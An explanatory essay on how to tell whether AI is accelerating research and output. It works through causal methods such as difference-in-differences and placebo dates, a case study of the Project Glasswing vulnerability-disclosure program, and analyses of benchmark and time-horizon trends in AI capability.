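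The number of papers per author depends on how an analyst assigns credit. If five people each write one paper alone, each has one. If they put all five names on all five papers, each has five, although the group has produced the same amount. Among authors who had posted a paper before 2020, Brand found a marked rise in the number of papers carrying their names. When he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was roughly flat. Larger teams therefore explain most of the rise.

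He also found no change in the number of theorems per paper or per 10,000 words. He then had AI agents check 4,800 proofs for errors. If mathematicians routinely used AI to check their work before posting it, the rate of errors that AI can catch should have fallen. In 2025 it rose, if anything, and some of the errors were simple algebra slips. This suggests many authors were not yet using AI for a step where it would clearly have helped, which supports the lag explanation for that period.

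Counts of papers can miss a real acceleration because papers differ in how much science they contain. Carollo and colleagues list the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's system settled in 2026, among the signs that AI speeds up research. It would add one paper to Brand's count. If every scientist made better discoveries but published the same number of papers per year, the count would stay flat. Brand doubts that this has happened, because researchers who could do better work in the same time would probably also write more, and AI reviewers rated recent theorems no more novel or important than older ones.

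### Putting a date on the lag

Output can stay flat even when an earlier stage of the work has sped up. Developers can write several times as much code while releases barely change, and in computer security AI can find flaws faster while vendors take as long as before to fix them. But someone who explains a flat series with a lag is forecasting that output will rise later, and without a date by which the rise should appear, that forecast will fit any data.

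Explaining flat output by a lag also requires evidence that something upstream has already sped up. There is plenty of such evidence for software. Where upstream work is flat too, as in Brand's counts of theorems, there is no gap between upstream work and final output for a lag to explain, and an observer has to argue instead that people have not yet adopted the technology.

If a lag is hiding the speed-up, the gap between early and late stages should close as people learn and reorganize, whereas a bottleneck would keep it open until something changes at the stage that limits output. Among developers in Demirer and colleagues' sample who adopted agents in early 2025, commits rose by far more than releases in the first 30 weeks. If releases were only late, their gain should have moved most of the way toward the gain in commits by the end of 2026. If the gain in releases is still near 20% then,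 the lag explanation fails for that group, and human work at the later stages is the more likely limit.

The right date to test a forecast depends on how noisy the series is. In van Norden's simulations for Canada, it took about five years to have an even chance of detecting a rise in productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Suppose someone predicts that AI will add that much to national productivity growth from the start of 2027. A test in 2029 would probably miss the rise even if the prediction were correct, and a flat result would refute it only some years after 2032. Forecasts about a company or an industry can use series that show changes sooner. The company studied by He and colleagues doubled its pull requests in ten months, so a similar company that has seen no rise after two years of heavy AI use can reasonably stop expecting one.

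Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that the AI boom will not appear in productivity data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things. This prediction has no date, and it is hard to tell when companies have met its condition. The extent of adoption is a better condition. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* suggests watching the share of work hours in which people use AI. Data on this share already exist, and forecasts of it for 2030 differ sharply. In David's account, the boom in manufacturing came once electric motors supplied about half of factory power. Someone who relies on that precedent could predict that productivity growth will rise by a stated amount within a few years of AI assisting half of all work hours, and would have to give up this explanation for the delay if it didn't.

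## How can AI be separated from other causes of a speed-up?

If output speeds up after an AI tool arrives, AI is only one possible cause. The table lists the most common other causes, which statisticians call confounders, and how each distorts an estimate of AI's contribution.

| Confounder | Example | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| More money, staff or compute | An AI company triples its research computing in the year its staff start using coding agents | Overstates AI's contribution, or understates it if the inputs shrink |
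| Changed counting rules | A vulnerability database starts to accept reports from more organizations | Overstates if the new rules count more, understates if they count less |
| Stronger incentives to report | A software company doubles its payments for reported flaws | Overstates |
| Effort aimed at the measure | A manager sets a target for pull requests, and programmers neglect work that the target ignores | Overstates |
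| Catching up after a slow spell | Laboratories publish the papers that a pandemic had delayed | Overstates |
| Another technology at the same time | Conventional code scanners improve in the year that AI models do | Overstates |

The effects of confounders multiply. Suppose a company discloses twice as many flaws as the year before. If a larger security team explains a 1.2-fold rise and broader counting rules explain a 1.25-fold rise, AI accounts for at most a 1.33-fold rise, or 2/(1.2 × 1.25). An analyst who credits AI with the whole doubling reports a gain of 100%, when AI contributed at most 33%.

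Dividing out the confounders in this way requires an estimate of each one's effect. A comparison group can remove the effects of even unmeasured causes, as long as they affect both groups equally.

### Difference-in-differences

The standard method subtracts the change in a group without AI from the change in a group with it:

effect = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

Difference-in-differences is arguably the most popular research design for estimating causal effects without an experiment (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*). Suppose a team that adopts an AI tool goes from 100 merged changes a year to 160, while a team without the tool goes from 50 to 60. The estimated effect is the first team's increase of 60 minus the second team's increase of 10, or 50 changes a year.

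The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted AI. The groups may start at different levels, but nothing other than AI may make one grow faster. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe what the first team would have done without the tool. The assumption also depends on the scale, since trends that are parallel in counts are usually not parallel in percentages. If the teams would instead have grown by the same percentage, the first would have reached 120 without AI, and the effect is 40.

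Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, describe two further assumptions. AI must have no effect before the date the analyst gives for its arrival, and one group's use of AI must not affect the other group. Allowing for AI in the comparison group and for unequal growth, the method actually measures

estimate = AI's effect on users − AI's effect on the comparison group + (users' other growth − comparison group's other growth)

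If the comparison group also uses some AI, the estimate of AI's effect is too low. If customers leave the comparison group for companies that use AI, AI's effect on that group is negative and the estimate is too high. Changes in staff, money and counting rules distort the estimate only to the extent that they differ between the two groups.

### Event studies and placebo dates

An event study repeats the calculation for every month, measuring how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in a month just before AI arrived. If trends were parallel, this difference should stay near zero until AI arrived and grow afterward.

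A constant gap between two groups before an event is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the gap would have stayed constant without the event. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. An event study would wrongly attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13.

Noise can also hide a difference in trends. Suppose AI has no effect, but one group was already growing faster by a constant amount each month. If the data are so noisy that the check for earlier differences would detect this only half the time, the analyst will also find a false effect of AI half the time, ten times the usual error rate of 5%. In simulations based on published economics papers, differences of this size often produced errors as large as the effects the papers reported.

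One remedy is to calculate how far the trends would have to depart from parallel to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the gap between them never moved by more than 10 percentage points before AI, and the estimated effect is 25. Ignoring noise, the gap would have to move by 2.5 times its largest earlier change to account for the whole effect without AI.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with a placebo date, as if AI had arrived at a time when it did not. If the method finds an effect there, a similar finding at the real date is weak evidence. The placebo can also be a product. Demirer and colleagues, for example, ran their analysis of coding tools on two products without AI.

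### Dose-response and tasks that AI does badly

If AI caused a change, people and tasks with more exposure to AI should have changed more. Epidemiologists call this pattern dose-response. One extreme comparison is between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, used both ideas to study a decline. Programmers post questions and answers on the website Stack Overflow, where activity had been shrinking for years. In the six months after ChatGPT's release it fell from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000. The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. A Russian and a Chinese site served countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two mathematics sites covered a subject in which its free version then scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school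 exams.

Posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% on average relative to the comparison sites, after allowing for each site's earlier trend, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of a third. The most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training text, tended to lose more posts than others, which supports the explanation that people were asking ChatGPT instead. Some Russian and Chinese users reached ChatGPT despite restrictions, so the estimate is probably too low.

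A task that AI does badly can serve as a control only until AI improves at it. A mathematics forum was a sensible control in 2023, but AI has since become strong at mathematics, so a researcher would now need a different control.

Exposure to AI can also coincide with other causes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI has put people out of work. It measures exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could affect, which ranges from 7% in construction to 74% in computing and mathematics. The outcome is roughly the probability that a worker in that occupation claims unemployment insurance in a given month.

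Claims rose in the most exposed occupations, but the rise began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and leveled off after its release. An earlier AI tool is unlikely to explain this. GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022 and was for programmers, but office staff and engineers saw the same early rise.

Interest rates fit the rise in unemployment claims better than AI does. The Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT's release, and claims rose more in occupations exposed to AI as rates went up. Frank and colleagues found that exposure to AI had a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappeared when they added interest rates to their model. The regression may attribute some of AI's effect to interest rates, since rates and AI use rose together for part of the period. It also misses graduates who never found a first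 job. But ChatGPT can't easily explain a rise in claims that began before its release.

### A worked case: Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. The program, Project Glasswing, started with 12 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic, and IBM joined in May. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London uses the program to estimate the model's effect in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

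Companies that adopt AI by choice are often already expanding. The design avoids this problem because Anthropic decided who got the model, though it picked major producers of widely used software rather than choosing at random.

For comparison, Mosk uses 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from using its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. The table shows how many flaws each group disclosed per month.

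| Group | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Glasswing firms | about 380 | about 1,500 | 4.0 |
| 267 Chinese firms | 157 | 193 | 1.2 |

If the Glasswing firms would otherwise have grown by the same percentage as the Chinese firms, access multiplied their disclosures by 4.0/1.2, or about 3.2. Microsoft and Google dominate that total. Mosk's main estimate gives every firm the same weight, using the model

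log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's common level + β·access + noise

where N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and access is 1 once the firm has Mythos and 0 otherwise. The month's common level absorbs anything that affects all firms alike. He finds a β of 0.784, which means that disclosures rose 2.2-fold relative to the Chinese firms, or by about 36 a month for the average Glasswing firm. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms gives a rise of between 2.0-fold and 2.4-fold. The result therefore does not depend on one company, though 13 is a small number.

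### Did the rise start too early?

The event study shows disclosures rising in March 2026, a month before Mythos launched. Anthropic's announcement said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, which included part of March, so Mosk measures the event study's gaps relative to February. Without that statement, an outside observer would have had good reason to suspect that something other than Mythos caused the rise.

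From October to January, the gap between the groups ranged from 0.48 below its February level to 0.03 above it on the logarithmic scale. These differences are not jointly statistically significant, but with 13 firms the test could easily miss a real difference. As a rough check, if the groups could have drifted apart by another 0.48 without Mythos, only about 0.3 of the 0.784 would remain, a rise of about 35%.

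Another AI model may explain part of the drift. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and the Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk adds a separate term for the Glasswing firms from February onward, the estimated effect of Mythos falls to a 1.6-fold rise, and the February term gives another 1.6-fold rise. The effects of the two AI models are hard to separate because the February term also covers March, when partners were already using Mythos. The February term would also capture any unrelated change at the Glasswing firms that month.

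Mosk also ran the analysis with a placebo launch in April 2025 and found a change of −3%, with a standard error of about 10%, so the method does not find an effect every spring. When he then allowed the Glasswing firms to have their own growth trend from January 2024, a 2.0-fold rise remained.

### Are Chinese firms a fair comparison?

Since 2021, Chinese firms have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and they may not share details with most organizations abroad. These rules would not distort the estimate if they stayed the same, but tightening them after April 2026 would have lowered Chinese disclosures and made Mythos look more effective. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese disclosures rose, and the share that independent organizations published without needing a vendor's cooperation fell only from 63% to 61%.

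He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, which resemble them more closely than the Chinese firms do. Relative to these companies, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%. This is significant only at the 10% level by the usual test. The comparison has to stop in May 2026, because on June 2 Anthropic extended Mythos access to roughly 150 more organizations without naming them, and some of the 26 may be among them. Some may also have had access from the start, since Anthropic gave it to more than 40 other unnamed organizations at the launch, and in that case 40% is an underestimate. The short window may also lower the estimate, because the effect measured against the Chinese firms was smaller in the first two months than later.

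Many outside researchers earn money by finding flaws in companies' software, and their movement between companies can also distort the comparison. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. This shift raised the comparison group's count, which makes Mythos look less effective than it was.

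### What caused the extra disclosures?

The breakdown of who found the flaws supports a role for Mythos but also suggests other causes. Flaws credited to the Glasswing firms' own teams rose eightfold, from about 4 to 32 per firm a month. Reports from outsiders tripled, from 18 to 54, which accounts for about 42% of the total rise. The independent researchers among these outsiders had no access to Mythos but could use public AI models, so AI may still explain much of their increase. In that case, the estimate measures more than the effect of early access.

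The dose-response test doesn't settle the matter either. Models find memory errors most easily, because a crash confirms the flaw. If Mythos drove the rise, one might expect memory errors to have risen most, but they rose by 90% and all other flaws by 116%. Mosk concludes that the model finds every kind of flaw, but the same pattern would appear if the firms had put more people and money into security.

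He has better evidence against the idea that firms published old reports they had held back. The number of published flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change, while the number published sooner rose sharply.

### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly, so this fall of two thirds does not show a large gain in security. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

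Dilution explains most of the difference, because attackers were not using most of the extra flaws disclosed. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If the firm discloses 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6%, even though customers face as many attacks as before.

Even the fall in the share is uncertain, and Mosk calls it suggestive. It is significant at one month but not at three when compared with the Chinese firms, and at three months but not at one when compared with the 26 other large firms. The Chinese comparison is especially weak here because evidence of attacks on Chinese products typically appears about 175 days after disclosure. Only eight of the Chinese flaws in his sample had been exploited within three months.

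The count of exploited flaws is imprecise too. The 95% interval for exploitation within three months runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 40%. Mythos could have prevented many attacks or modestly increased them without this study detecting it. Any prevention should also take time to appear, because attackers had largely prepared their mid-2026 attacks before the launch.

Mosk acknowledges several other limits. He observes only the flaws that firms disclose, which may be a small share of those they find. Anthropic said that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while his estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. He also can't tell whether users installed the fixes. Because Chinese firms have their own AI models, he estimates the advantage of Mythos over weaker AI, and the effect of AI compared with no AI could be larger.

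### A failure: news headlines

Without a comparison group, a before-and-after study can find an effect at almost any date. For *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) collected 451 million headlines and links from news websites between 2016 and June 2023. They measured 175 features of each text, such as how often it used pronouns, numbers or superlatives, and took daily averages. For each feature they fitted a line that could jump and bend when ChatGPT was released, and did the same for Microsoft Copilot. They counted a significant bend as a lasting change.

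They then used the release dates of earlier models as controls. One was Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021 but, as far as they know, never opened to the public, so it could hardly have changed how journalists wrote headlines. Yet of the 104 features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 had also appeared to change after at least one earlier model.

Brogly and McElroy discarded those 91 features and reported the other 13 as possible effects of AI. But their method found so many effects where there could be none that there is little reason to trust the remaining 13. With 175 features and two release dates, chance alone would produce between 9 and 17 significant features even if every assumption held. The assumptions did not hold, because the study did not correct for autocorrelation. Brogly and McElroy acknowledge this and say they could not control for other influences on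 the headlines.

Mosk's study does better mainly because it can compare disclosures with those from firms without Mythos in the same months. For headlines, a similar design might compare news sites that adopted AI with sites that banned it, or look at languages in which 2023 models wrote badly. The placebo dates were still useful because they exposed a problem that a study of ChatGPT's release alone would have missed.

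### When everyone has the technology

A technology's effect is hardest to isolate when it reaches everyone at once. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) states that once every group has the technology, methods that need a comparison group cannot recover its effect in later periods. Data from before that point can still show the early effects, but later models may have very different effects.

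Comparing late adopters of AI with people who adopted earlier can give a misleading estimate of AI's effect. Suppose early adopters become 10% more productive in their first year with AI and another 20% in their second, as models improve. Late adopters start in that second year and gain 10%. The comparison for that year gives 10 − 20, or −10 percentage points, so AI appears to have made late adopters less productive although it helped everyone. Roth and colleagues call such comparisons "forbidden" and recommend comparing adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, a group that shrinks each year.

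When AI use rises more in one group than in another, analysts can also estimate its effect by dividing the extra growth in output by the extra growth in use. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) shows that this ratio is valid only if, among other conditions, the effect on people who used the technology throughout stays the same. That condition fails for AI whenever models improve.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. AI raises a user's output by 10% in the first year and 30% in the second. The share of staff using it rises from 60% to 80% at one company and from 20% to 30% at another. Average output at the first company goes from 6% above the no-AI level to 24% above it, a gain of 18 points. At the second it goes from 2% to 9% above, a gain of 7 points. The first company's output gain is 11 points larger and its growth in use is 10 points larger. Dividing 11 by 10 gives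 an estimate that AI raises each user's output by 110%, when the true figure is 30% even in the second year.

Comparing heavy with light users also misses any effect AI has on both groups. If AI raises light users' output by 20% and heavy users' output by 30%, the comparison shows a gain of only 10 points. If an AI company's whole research staff uses the same models, even that difference may be too small to measure, and the company's growing supply of compute also raises output.

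The date of AI's arrival is also uncertain. Frank and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's release suddenly changed public awareness, while the models had been improving before it and kept improving afterward. Employers may also react to what they expect AI to do later, so some effects can appear before the technology does.

Taking the technology away from some people creates a comparison group again. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023, and economists compared programmers there with programmers elsewhere. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, and less experienced programmers did better without it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the study covered 36,000 GitHub users, but that the ban was short, some users had probably never used ChatGPT,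 and others could get around the block. All three would push the estimate toward zero. Studying a ban also shows the effect of suddenly losing a tool, which can differ from the gain from adopting it, because people may by then have reorganized their work around it or let old skills fade.

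## Has the pace of AI progress picked up?

The record of past models is enough to tell whether the pace of AI progress changed, without a comparison group. It shows that on tasks a computer can grade, the best AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before. Progress in Anthropic's own models also sped up in late 2025. The size of both changes is much less certain, because it depends on the scale analysts use and which models they include.

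### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration in four measures of what models can do.

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined into one score | Faster |
| METR's time horizon, as a logarithm | Length of software tasks that models complete half the time | Faster |
| Mathematics index | Problems from competition to research level | Faster |
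| WeirdML index | Machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No change |

It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and five were smooth curves that bend upward. The eighth used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

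A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch compared the curves by their forecasts. Its procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation, and for the capabilities index it ran as follows:

1. Fit each curve to the models released up to June 2024.
2. Use the curve to predict the scores of the next six months, and record the typical error.
3. Add the next model to the fitted data and repeat until the data run out.
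4. Average the errors and rank the curves.

The straight line did worse than the alternatives on three of the four measures. The pair of lines did best. In that fit, reasoning models start with a one-time jump and then improve 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. The result held when Epoch counted only record-setting models, when it counted all the main releases of three large companies, and when it used two versions with daily data. Several of the smooth curves forecast about as well, so Epoch does not give a precise growth rate.

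Fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication in April 2026, so the ranking depends on only a few independent forecasts. The split by type of model also partly reflects hindsight, since analysts already knew that reasoning models had pulled ahead. The case for acceleration is still good, because nearly every alternative to the straight line also bends upward.

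WeirdML may be the exception because companies have not trained models to work with so few attempts and no tools. But only about a year of its data comes from before reasoning models. That baseline is so short that even a large change could go undetected, so the flat result is weak evidence that nothing changed.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a program can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This method is harder to use where nobody can check an answer quickly, so progress there may not have sped up as much.

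The timing suggests that this change in training caused the speed-up. Within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models compute for longer before answering, and released the first reasoning models, while coding agents were still weak. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that nobody at the time attributed the speed-up to AI's help with research.

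The exact date is uncertain, since Epoch's earlier analysis put the start of the faster trend in early 2024, months before o1-preview. A jump in scores when reasoning models arrived may explain part of this gap. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year, jumps 3 points when reasoning models arrive, and then gains 16 points a year. The new line, extended backward, meets the old one before the jump, so an analyst who fits two connected lines could date the change up to four and a half months too early.

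### How long a task can models complete?

METR's time horizon gives a second record of the change. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a task takes people, then found the task length at which that chance is 50%. For OpenAI's o3, this 50% time horizon was about 110 minutes of human work, though the model usually needs far less time.

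They estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that it might have grown faster since 2024. Later estimates used more models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, used METR's revised set of tasks.

| Source | Models from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
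|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2025 | about 3 months | 16-fold |

Some of the difference between the last rows and Greenblatt's may come from changes to the tasks, since METR added longer ones and removed flawed ones between the two. METR extended the set again in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months and describes growth as still exponential. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the logarithm of the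 horizon rises 1.75 times as fast. Epoch's 2-to-3-fold figure compares reasoning models with other models, so the two estimates need not agree exactly.

The time horizon of any single model is very uncertain. METR treats the average time people took on each task as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and some had no successful ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty, which widens the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

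A constant error does not affect the slope on a logarithmic scale, but an error that grows with task length does. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not published the necessary data.

Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor may also not always make the task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress would therefore have seemed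 to speed up as models crossed that range, even if they were improving at a constant pace. This could exaggerate the acceleration up to 2024, but it can't explain the short doubling times since the spring of 2025, when o3 was already well past 30 minutes.

The answer also depends on the success rate. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% success was somewhat above the trend, at about 14 hours by METR's first estimate. Its horizon at 80% success was about one hour, on the trend or slightly below it. The two horizons had previously risen together, so the recent 50% figures may partly reflect noise.

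### One model above the trend

Claude Mythos Preview prompted a public argument in April 2026 about whether AI progress had sped up again. Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, AECI, includes internal benchmarks. On AECI, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points above Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Gains of that size had previously taken about six months.

Anthropic fitted a line with a bend to its models' scores. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold, but almost all the evidence for the new slope then comes from Mythos. A 2-point error in the score of a model released two months after the bend changes the new slope by 12 points a year, about three-quarters of the old slope, while the same error a year after the bend changes it by 2.

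The apparent speed-up depends as much on the release date. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written that spring, that Anthropic had not yet fully released Mythos. If a full release took another month, the model gained six months' progress in three months rather than two, and the apparent speed-up falls from threefold to twofold.

Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, perhaps combined with Anthropic catching up after a slow period, and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. A company can make one such increase in size without being able to repeat it every few months, so the result would be a one-time jump. The April 2026 data were not enough to distinguish this from a faster trend.

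Outside estimates that included models from all companies put Mythos on trend. Todd suspected that Epoch's index and Anthropic's contained different tasks. A reader replied that both comparisons used Anthropic's scores, and that the outside estimate had only converted them to Epoch's scale so that it could include OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos was therefore far above Anthropic's earlier trend but close to the industry's.

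The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after Mythos and did not settle the argument either. It scored 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos. Because it scored lower than Mythos, it had no effect on a trend of record-setting models. Todd suggested waiting for the next one or two major releases and for METR's measurement of Mythos at 80% success.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

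The evidence became clearer with later models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal Anthropic data, including scores for unreleased models. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29.

The table gives AECI's growth since October 2025 relative to its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

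| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models of all developers included | 1.4 |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings almost two years of progress at the old pace. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow them to publish. METR also attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, a separate judgment with its own uncertainty.

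The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores and leaves out the choice of models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The estimates range from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how hard the benchmark tasks are assumed to be. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The unreleased models matter because they add observations after the suspected change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There may still have been both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times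 the old one also fits the data quite well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than the same number of separate models would.

METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which is right. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The other companies' scores would then be inflated, and including them would hide part of a real speed-up.

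Nostalgebraist suggests a way both numbers could be roughly correct. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, which is visible in the public scores on Epoch's index. Each company therefore accelerated once, and the best available model from any company has not started improving at four times the original rate.

Suppose Company X gains 8 points a year and moves to 16 in 2024, while Company Y gains 9 a year and moves to 18 at the end of 2025. X holds the record after 2024, until Y overtakes it. The record rises by 8 or 9 points a year at first, then by 16, then by 18. Y's pace doubles at the end of 2025, but the record's pace rises by only an eighth, from 16 to 18. Someone tracking only Y would therefore report a very different acceleration from someone tracking the whole industry.

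If this account is right, Anthropic's late speed-up might have come from the training methods that OpenAI had used a year earlier. That would change the explanation for the speed-up, but not METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic rose.

### Scores close to the ceiling

METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models answer almost everything correctly. Saturation can make a slope look too steep or too shallow.

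Raw scores flatten near 100%, and capability indexes correct for this. Inverting the S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues, with a slope α of 1, gives

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the score and D the benchmark's difficulty. The table shows how much capability one more percentage point represents.

| Score rises from | Capability rises by |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.04 |
| 90% to 91% | 0.12 |
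| 95% to 96% | 0.23 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 |

One point near the top of the scale counts almost 18 times as much as one in the middle, so a few lucky answers can look like months of progress. Saturation makes the error bars much wider for a new model above the trend.

Faulty questions have the opposite effect. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model's capability relative to the benchmark rises by 1 a year, from 1 to 5. Analysts who don't know about the errors will measure yearly gains of 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, and report a sharp slowdown. If they know the true ceiling, they can divide the scores by 0.97 first and recover the steady pace. Epoch made this kind of correction for WeirdML, using ceilings the benchmark's makers supplied.

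Assumptions about task difficulty matter most when a model solves all but a few tasks, because its place on the scale then depends on how much harder those few are than the rest. Solving them adds little to the index if analysts assume they are only slightly harder, but a lot if analysts assume a long tail of very hard tasks. This is probably part of why METR's estimate for Anthropic varied so widely.

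The time horizon has the same problem for long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, which METR added in May 2026 when it put an early version of Mythos Preview on its chart. Lee (2026) had warned a month earlier in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. Todd estimated a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, but the longest task in METR's set took people 30 hours.

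Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80% success, which determines the shape of its success curve. If stronger models' curves have the same shape, we can roughly estimate their scores. On a 30-hour task, a model with a 14-hour horizon would succeed 40% of the time, one with a 40-hour horizon 54% of the time, and one with a 100-hour horizon 65% of the time. On a set of ten such tasks, the last two models would differ by about one solved task, so a doubling time estimated from models in that range would mostly reflect chance.

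Adding harder tasks makes it possible to measure stronger models, but it also changes the measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the report on METR's extended set, adds in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to time and few people complete them, so the points that most affect the latest slope have the least human data.

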